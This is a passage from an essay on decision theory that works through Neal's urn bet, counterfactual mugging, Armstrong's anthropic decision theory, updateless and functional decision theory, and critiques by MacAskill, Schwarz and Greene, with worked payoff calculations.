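The same critic still held that Neal had solved a more convenient problem. The original puzzle didn't say that people choose independently, and it let them discuss what to do beforehand. On this view, the conflict is between two estimates of what accepting is worth, −$20 and +$5.60, and it remains whatever any individual green holder does.

Neal replies that the two estimates are consistent. Ana has learned something relevant, so she should now think it would be good if all the green holders accepted. He says that if she could force them to accept by cheating, and had no moral objection, she should.

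That sounds like the mistake that costs the group $20, but whether it is depends on who can cheat. Suppose only Ana has a button that makes the bet go ahead, and she plans to press it if she draws green. There is a 45% chance that the urn is mostly green and she presses the button, and a 5% chance that it is mostly red and she presses it, so even before the draw the plan is worth 0.45 × 12 − 0.05 × 52 = +$2.80. If everyone has a button and the same plan, someone will draw green and press theirs whichever urn is used, so the plan is worth −$20. Neal is therefore right when only one person can cheat, and his critics are right that twenty people can't all reason as though each were the only one.

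Neal was responding to a solution by the forum user Ape in the coat, who thinks Ana should use a different probability when she decides for the group. Someone draws a green ball whichever urn is used, so learning that someone sees green leaves the two urns equally likely. At that probability of 1/2, accepting is again worth −$20. Neal objects that this gives one person two probabilities for the same thing. Ape in the coat replies that "this person sees green" and "any person sees green" are different events, and that the question of who is who lies outside probability theory.

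The two events are different, but Ana knows that both have happened. If a stranger offered her a private bet at even odds that the urn was mostly green, she should take it, since people in her position win nine times out of ten. So she still needs the 90% probability. Using 1/2 for the group's bet gives a good result, but that result alone doesn't justify using it.

In Yudkowsky's version, the reason not to update might come from how people should think when they could be any of several exact copies. If Ana regards herself as a random one of the twenty copies, waking in a green room gives her the same 90%. If she counts only the copies who see exactly what she sees, she should expect at least one either way, so she stays at 1/2. Under EDT she then refuses, as planned. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that somebody could reject the 90% on such grounds, but denies that EDT's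 bad results are themselves a reason to reject that number, because what an agent should believe needn't suit her decision theory.

Using 1/2 for this reason also makes her choice sensitive to trivial differences. *outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* suggests imagining that each agent has a number tattooed on it and describing its goals in terms of that number instead of "me". If Ana can read her own number, 7, then no other copy has quite the same evidence. Number 7 is nine times as likely to wake in a green room on one result as on the other, so the probability is 90% again and EDT recommends accepting, even though the tattoo hasn't changed the value of any plan. In Neal's version, the agents are ordinary people with names and faces, so the probability is 90% without any tattoos.

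### If a quantum event chooses the urn

Now suppose a quantum event chooses the urn, with a weight of 1/2 for each, and further quantum events determine who draws which ball. If many-worlds is true, the group has the mostly green urn in branches with a combined weight of 1/2, and the other urn in branches with the same combined weight.

When Ana sees a green ball, she learns something about which kind of branch she is in. The weights of the two kinds don't change. If she has all-branch values, follows EDT, and expects the green holders in every branch to choose as she does, accepting is worth

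0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −20,

the same as before the draw. She refuses, and has no wish to have been bound. In the quantum mugging, these values led an EDT agent to hand over $100. Here they lead her to turn down a bet that looks favorable from where she stands, and in both cases she does what she would have planned.

With own-branch values, Ana cares only about her own group's urn. She is 90% confident that it's the mostly green one, so accepting is worth $5.60 to her and she breaks the agreement, just as she would in a single world.

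All-branch values restore the −$20 only if people's choices match widely enough. In most of the branches with the mostly red urn, Ana has a red ball and two other people decide, so caring about those branches helps little if her choice is no evidence of what those people will do. If she thought other versions of herself would choose as she does, but the other nineteen people would each accept independently with probability p, her acceptance would be worth 0.45 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.05 × 52 × p. This is half of Neal's expression, so it's positive when p is above 0.955.

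The remedy also works only if the event is quantum, but Yudkowsky used a logical coin, an unknown binary digit of pi. If Ana is 90% sure that the digit gave the mostly green result, her concern for the other branches gives her no reason to refuse, and accepting is worth $5.60 again.

Participants in the thread on Psy-Kosh's charity version argued about whether anyone could sensibly have own-branch values. One proposed that yea and nay are each correct at the time for someone who cares far more about children in her own branch, but didn't think people should care that way. Another asked why quantum mechanics was relevant, since the expected values are the same without it. This critic argued that if yea were better for every decider, always saying yea should do better overall, and it doesn't.

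The first participant answered that yea is better only for deciders. A decider expects the charity in her branch to get $910 if the plan is yea. A non-decider probably lives in a branch where the coin landed heads, so she expects the charity in hers to get 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190. The average is $550, less than the $700 from nay. Each decider can gain from a plan that is bad overall without contradiction, because the plan is very bad for the people who don't vote.

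The critic still found such an agent bewildering. Its preferences would change whenever a coin landed, and it would do well to blind and deafen itself so that it never learned it was a decider. The participant agreed that this would be an excellent strategy, leaving aside the physical harm, but pointed out that people like this are easy to imagine. Someone who has never heard of many-worlds doesn't think about other branches, and someone who accepts it may still care more about people who feel near.

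The critic's complaint describes reflective inconsistency well, but it doesn't show that own-branch values are incoherent. The example of a person who doesn't believe in many-worlds also helps the critic less than it might seem to help the participant. This person thinks there is only one outcome and cares no less about distant children, yet under EDT she still departs from the best plan, so a change in whom she cares about can't be the whole explanation.

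### Selfish and altruistic agents

Everyone wants the same thing in the charity version, and equal shares have much the same effect in the urn bet. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) considers copies that may want different things. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Each time she wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the problem is to find the most she should pay for it.

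Armstrong avoids asking how probable tails is once she is awake. He gives heads and tails their ordinary probabilities of 1/2 and assumes that identical copies make identical choices. Suppose the price is x. If Beauty wants the largest total for all her copies, a plan of buying is worth

0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to £2/3. If she wants the highest average, the two purchases on tails count as one. The plan is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x, and she should pay only up to £1/2.

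| What Beauty values | The most she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause to which all her copies give their money | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, including whichever single copy exists if the coin lands heads | £1/2 |
| Herself, as one particular individual who might not have existed | £2/3 |

Selfishness appears twice because, as Armstrong points out, it's harder to define than altruism. Suppose the experimenters create Beauty for the experiment, but if the coin lands heads, they may create her double, Snow White, instead. A selfish Beauty might count Snow White's loss in that case as her own, because their minds are identical, or she might consider it irrelevant to her. The first attitude gives £1/2 and the second £2/3.

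The average also depends on whom Beauty includes. If she averages over her copies and ten other people, she should pay up to about £0.65, and this maximum approaches £2/3 as the number of other people grows. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem with self-locating probabilities, which can change depending on which observers a person counts herself among. In his terms, the choice of whom to include is a question of whom Beauty cares about.

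The same double counting can occur with the coupon as with the urn bet. If Beauty, as a thirder, gives tails a probability of 2/3 and then applies EDT, counting both purchases on tails, she values buying at 2/3 × 2 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x. She will therefore pay up to £0.80, although buying at any price above £2/3 loses money on average. Armstrong notes that EDT with a halfer's beliefs generally leads to the same choices as CDT with a thirder's, so an agent's behavior doesn't reveal which beliefs she has.

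His distinction between kinds of values matters a great deal in the urn bet if the twenty people stop sharing the money. Suppose each green holder wins $1 for herself and each red holder loses $3. Before the draw, each person expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −$1 if the bet goes ahead, so even selfish people will agree to refuse. But once Ana has a green ball, she can only gain from the bet, whichever urn it is, so the 90% no longer affects her choice. Under CDT, accepting is worth (0.9p¹⁷ + 0.1p) × $1 to her. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so CDT now recommends breaking the agreement at any such p, and so does EDT.

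Neal's defense of CDT therefore works only while the green holders still care about the group's total. If Ana cares as much about the red holders' losses as about her own gain, his expression applies again and she should refuse. Armstrong's rule about planning has a similar exception. Beauty can commit herself to a later choice unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. People who all think "everything to me" sound as though they agree, but after the draw each wants a different person to benefit.

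Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings to cover agents who aren't identical. A linking is a limit on which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it's self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming because both will cooperate if they believe it, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because both will act on that belief in the same way. An agent who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then picks the best option using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

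In the urn bet with shared winnings, Ana therefore treats all the green holders as choosing alike but keeps the probability of each urn at 1/2. Accepting is worth −$20, so she refuses. With the reversed payoffs, the green holders can all choose the same probability of accepting, and they reach the plan worth $21.09. The theory keeps EDT's connection between similar agents but drops the update that made this connection lose money.

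A causal theorist can object that linkings bring in EDT's reasoning under another name. Armstrong anticipates this objection and answers that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to reason this way. He adds that CDT also rests on a self-confirming belief, that everyone will choose as if their choices were independent. If twenty people believe this, they will make it true, and whether they then refuse the bet or lose $20 depends on what they expect each other to do.

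## Does choosing a policy instead of an act settle the matter?

Armstrong's theory leaves the probability of each urn at 1/2 and keeps the green holders out of a losing bet by having them choose together. Wei Dai had proposed a more general rule of this kind, called updateless decision theory (UDT), on LessWrong in 2009. An agent who follows UDT chooses the policy that looked best before she saw her evidence and follows it, instead of choosing the act that looks best given what she has just seen.

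### Scoring the policies

UDT has three steps:

1. List the policies. Each one names an act for every situation the agent might face.
2. Score each policy by the probabilities she held before the evidence arrived: value of a policy = sum over w of P₀(w) × u(w under that policy). Here each w is a way the world might be, P₀ is her earlier probability for it, and u is the worth to her of what then happens.
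3. Take the policy with the highest score, look up the situation she is actually in, and carry out the instruction.

She does use her evidence, but only at the third step. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches and has since learned that she prefers hummus. He objects that an agent who goes by her earlier probabilities would order avocado. Abram Demski, who defends UDT in the comments, replies that "order whichever I turn out to prefer" is also a policy, and a better one. Suppose she once gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favorite, and that her favorite is worth 10 and the other sandwich 6. Always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while ordering whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 10. In ordinary problems like this one,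 UDT and updating lead to the same choice.

The advice differs in the mugging, where the policy of paying scores 4,950 and the policy of refusing scores zero. Both scores weight heads and tails at 1/2 each. With an ordinary coin, these weights are Ana's probabilities before the toss. With a quantum coin they are the branch weights, and with a digit of pi they express her ignorance before she learned the digit. The calculation is the same in all three cases, so under UDT she always pays. An EDT agent with all-branch values pays only if she gives many-worlds a probability of at least about 2%, whereas a UDT agent pays even if she is certain that many-worlds is false.

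The second step is harder to justify for the digit of pi, because P₀ has to include a mathematical falsehood among the ways the world might be. Demski says UDT is well defined for a single player facing a known set of possibilities, but that this case excludes uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

UDT also restricts what an agent can care about. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that u ranges over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is "me". Ana-down may care only about the branch she is now in, but she can't express this preference in the formula, because before the toss neither branch was yet hers. The commenter concludes that UDT "forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies". Another participant suggests that Ana could define u to count only people who have seen tails and made no commitment, and UDT would then recommend refusing. The commenter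 replies that this would make her selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and that she might well hesitate to adopt such values. So an Ana who cares only about her own branch can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the theory, because it scores policies by values she doesn't have.

### What functional decision theory supposes

To score a policy, Ana has to know what else would be different if she followed it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), she imagines that her decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, gives a different output. Everything that depends on the output changes with it, including her own act, the acts of exact copies, and the forecast of a predictor who modeled the procedure. Everything else stays the same.

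When evaluating an act, CDT varies only the act and its effects, so the forecast stays fixed. EDT also varies her beliefs about anything the act is evidence of, which can go too far. In XOR blackmail, Ana's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on getting the letter. The letter arrives. If she pays, she can infer that the house has no termites, and if she refuses, that it does. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, and recommends paying.

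But the termites don't depend on how Ana decides. Suppose 1% of houses have them. The two policies are then worth:

- Pay: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990.
- Refuse: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000.

People who refuse have termites just as often and get fewer letters. FDT recommends refusing, as does CDT.

However, FDT requires Ana to suppose something impossible. If the function in fact outputs "pay", then "the function outputs 'refuse'" is a mathematical falsehood, like "there is a largest prime". Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians accept any conclusion that follows from such a supposition, and that everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. FDT needs a way to suppose the falsehood without these consequences,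 and Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding one is an open problem. Schwarz adds that they would have to say whether the theory's outputs for other problems stay fixed under the supposition. If they don't, FDT may recommend an act because a different act would be useful in a different problem.

MacDermott and colleagues compare how an agent could learn what she needs to know to apply each theory. For EDT, she could watch similar agents and record their choices and results. For CDT, she could run a randomized trial that assigns acts to such agents in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For FDT, she would need to know what happens when a function has a different output, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT, which ranks policies only by how well people who have them can expect to do, is probably an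 adequate substitute for FDT.

It is also unclear which cases FDT covers. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT seems to treat the connection as just a statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also imagines a physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change in the process would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski had suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes in the Scottish case, as Neal does for predictors of this kind.

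### Linking choices and declining to update

FDT changes CDT in two ways that people often discuss as one. It links an agent's choice to the output of similar procedures elsewhere, and it evaluates her policy without updating on what she has seen. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two changes by defining an updating and an updateless version of each theory. The table gives each version's verdict on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and on the prisoner's dilemma with an identical twin. The last column applies the same definitions to the mugging in a single world, assuming that Ana's policy is a cause of the forecast.

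| Theory | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updating FDT | Two boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect | Pay |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

Before they choose, the twins see nothing that distinguishes one possible situation from another, so it makes no difference whether they update. They cooperate only if they treat their choices as linked. In the mugging, it does matter whether the agent updates, and treating her choice and the forecast as linked isn't enough. An updating FDT agent believes that the forecast matches her choice, but she has seen tails, so she can't win anything from the forecast.

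An updateless agent both chooses a policy and ignores her observation when scoring that policy. If Ana chooses a policy but scores it after seeing tails, paying is worth −$100. If she ignores the tails but evaluates only her act by CDT's rule, she holds fixed the probability that the predictor forecast payment, and refusing comes out $50 better. A CDT agent who valued all branches got the same result when the coin was quantum. The results match because keeping the heads term at its old probability has the same effect as caring about a heads branch of equal weight.

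This also explains when a same-history copy matters. If an updating FDT agent has all-branch values and the coin is quantum, seeing tails doesn't remove the heads branch from her calculation. She treats the forecast in that branch as depending on her procedure, so she values paying at 4,950, but only if Ana-up exists. An agent who never updates keeps the heads term anyway, so she gets the same value whether or not anybody saw heads.

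### Paying when the prize is already lost

Ana knows that the coin landed tails. If she pays, she will lose $100, and nothing else will happen. MacAskill turns this objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings the most. UDT and FDT both violate this principle in the mugging.

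He thinks a case called Bomb makes the violation look much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note saying that it had forecast Right. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect. According to FDT, she should take Left.

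A policy of taking Left even after seeing the bomb gives her a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise costs nothing. A policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left therefore scores higher unless she considers burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill finds this recommendation more implausible than any that critics have attributed to EDT or CDT.

Demski replies that a decision problem should come with a definite account of how agents get into it. The story of Bomb implies that other outcomes were possible, and he thinks we should judge agents by how they do across all of them. If a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking Left faced the problem, about one would burn and the rest would each save $100. That is a good defense of the policy, but MacAskill's principle concerns what the unlucky agent should do when she is looking at the bomb.

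UDT's advice also depends on what the predictor's model of her saw. If the model saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it's empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so UDT tells her to take Right. UDT tells her to take Left despite the bomb only if the model saw the bomb too. In that case she may be the model, which gives her another reason to choose Left if she cares about the real agent.

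Pointing to the +4,950 isn't enough to argue Ana out of refusing, because the whole gain comes from heads and she is asking why heads should still count. A defender of UDT does better to address people who are thinking about such games in advance, because both results are still ahead of them. This doesn't help persuade Ana if she had never heard of the game until the coin landed.

### Does doing well as a type make an act rational?

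Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT largely on the grounds that its agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz denies that this would make their acts rational. In his example, someone can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because the blackmailer seldom targets people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to be. Among people who face the demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined.

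Even as a policy, refusing is better than paying only if the blackmailer very rarely sends demands to refusers by mistake. If ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, fewer than one refuser in 100,000 must get a demand.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. Suppose life without children is worth 10 to him, life with them 4, and never having existed 0. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that he wouldn't exist had FDT recommended against having children, FDT assigns a value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 to not having them and 4 to having them, so he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position notices that he already exists, doesn't have children, and gets 10. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional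 Decision Theory* accepts the conclusion and says that a winning agent would have children, but the man already exists, so his choice can't affect whether he does.

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents who do well is to give a CDT agent different values. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who cared equally about both sentences would stay silent under CDT. Her silence cuts the combined total from 10 years to 8 if the other prisoner confesses, and from 8 to 2 if the other stays silent. This works because her silence causes the other prisoner to get a shorter sentence. Changing her values this way wouldn't make Ana pay in the quantum mugging, where a CDT agent who cared fully about both branches still refused.

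Whether one-boxers do better than two-boxers at all depends on which problems they meet. In Schwarz, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a demon offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. With perfect forecasts, the payoffs are:

| | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
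|---|---|---|
| People who take one box in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| People who take both in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose an agent will face either the original Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge. Being disposed to take one box in the original is better only if the chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge is below about 49.97%. A commenter replies that in ordinary life many people reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wonders how much of this depends on treating people as caring only about money, since real people also value integrity and each other's welfare.

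Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair because it rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. They need to define "a different problem" carefully, because the mugging also rewards Ana on heads for what she would do in a situation she isn't in. It counts as fair only because heads and tails belong to one problem. UDT doesn't need this distinction. It scores policies over everything the agent might meet, so Newcomb's Revenge becomes another term in the sum, weighted by the probability the agent gave it beforehand.

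Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that success matters, but argues that success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT because that success doesn't generalize. EDT agents get rich when one box is opaque. When both boxes are transparent, they take both, as CDT agents do, and usually leave with $1,000. So anyone who favors EDT because its agents get rich should reject it in the transparent case.

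Greene compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing a drug, who must decide which variable to change and which to hold constant. If only the act varied and the forecast stayed the same, taking both boxes would always bring $1,000 more. If the experiment instead varied the agents' decision theories and let the predictor examine them, those who take one box would get about a million. Both results are correct, but Greene prefers the second experiment because it seems odd that being rational would hold people back once false beliefs, limited ability and luck have been ruled out. He excludes tests that reward or punish agents for following a particular theory, which would be like poisoning everyone who took a drug and concluding that the drug failed. He still suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

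In the mugging, whether payers come out ahead depends on who is in the sample. If 100 payers enter before a fair coin is tossed for each, about 50 lose $100 and 50 win $10,000, a total gain of about $495,000. If the sample contains only people whose coin has landed tails, every payer loses. Greene starts the experiment when an agent can first adopt a decision theory. That starting point favors paying if the predictor examines her afterward. But if the prediction was made before she was born, he says, the experiment would test whatever produced her, not her own rationality. UDT recommends paying even in that case.

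MacAskill prefers to assess acts and people separately. CDT can then say that refusing is the right act, but that the right sort of person to be is one who would pay, when being that sort of person has good effects. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* similarly holds that decision theory is about wise decisions, not desirable dispositions. A reader objects that the author has won the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* says the two sides have reached an impasse and proposes understanding theories like FDT as theories of commitment. That would make them compatible with much of what Schwarz says, but it would give Ana no answer if she never committed to anything.

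### Which earlier state of knowledge?

UDT tells Ana to use the probabilities she held before the evidence, but she has held many probabilities in her life. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), by the forum user MBlume, replaces the coin with a marble that has been sitting in an urn for years. If it's red, the predictor gives Ana 1,000 units of value, provided she would have given up 1,000 if it were blue. With a probability p for red, the policy of paying is worth

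1,000p − 1,000 × (1 − p) = 2,000p − 1,000,

so it's the better policy only if p is above 1/2. Ana has spent much of her life investigating the marble, and her estimate has gone up and down. Without her knowledge, other people have also been running a prediction market on its color. Now the predictor shows her the market's price history, tells her that the marble is blue, and asks her to pay. With some illustrative numbers:

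| State of knowledge | Probability of red | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knew anything about the marble | 50% | 0 |
| After her first investigation | 70% | +400 |
| After a later one | 40% | −200 |
| At the market's last price | 20% | −600 |
| After the predictor tells her the color | 0% | −1,000 |

One commenter says that Ana should act on all the information she has, which means using the bottom row and refusing. Another says that she should use the probability of red given that the game takes place, so looking in the urn after the predictor has announced the color doesn't count. This commenter compares the problem to hindsight bias in legal cases, where a court may have to ask how likely an accident looked before it happened. The comparison helps to exclude the bottom row, but not to choose among the others or to decide whether Ana should count a market she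 had never heard of.

This difficulty is easy to miss with Nesov's stakes. With $10,000 against $100, paying is the better policy at any probability of heads above about 1%, so it would be better under each of the first four rows. When the stakes are closer to even, the better policy depends on which row is used. Even with Nesov's stakes, Ana needs an earlier probability of meeting his predictor rather than the rival who rewards people for refusing.

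Choosing a strategy before having any evidence doesn't make the choice easier. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to follow the strategy she would choose from her initial credences, the ones she would have with no evidence. Greene argues that this theory must score strategies by their causal effects if it is to recommend smoking in the lesion case. In Newcomb's problem, a strategy of taking one box then has a good effect only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. Suppose the predictor made its forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know what day it is, so her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that she exists before that moment. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, she should take one box only if this probability is above 0.001. Greene thinks such credences are vague or impossible to specify. He suggests that FDT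 might avoid the problem because its counterfactuals don't depend on time, but FDT still needs probabilities for everything else.

A logical coin makes the question harder. If the predictor uses the millionth digit of pi, Ana can use the even odds she would have given before looking it up. If it uses the first digit, which is 3, she has probably known the answer since school, and there may never have been a time when she understood the offer but didn't know the digit. Few people would pay the predictor in that case. A UDT agent who refuses has to explain why P₀ should include her knowledge of the first digit but not of the millionth.
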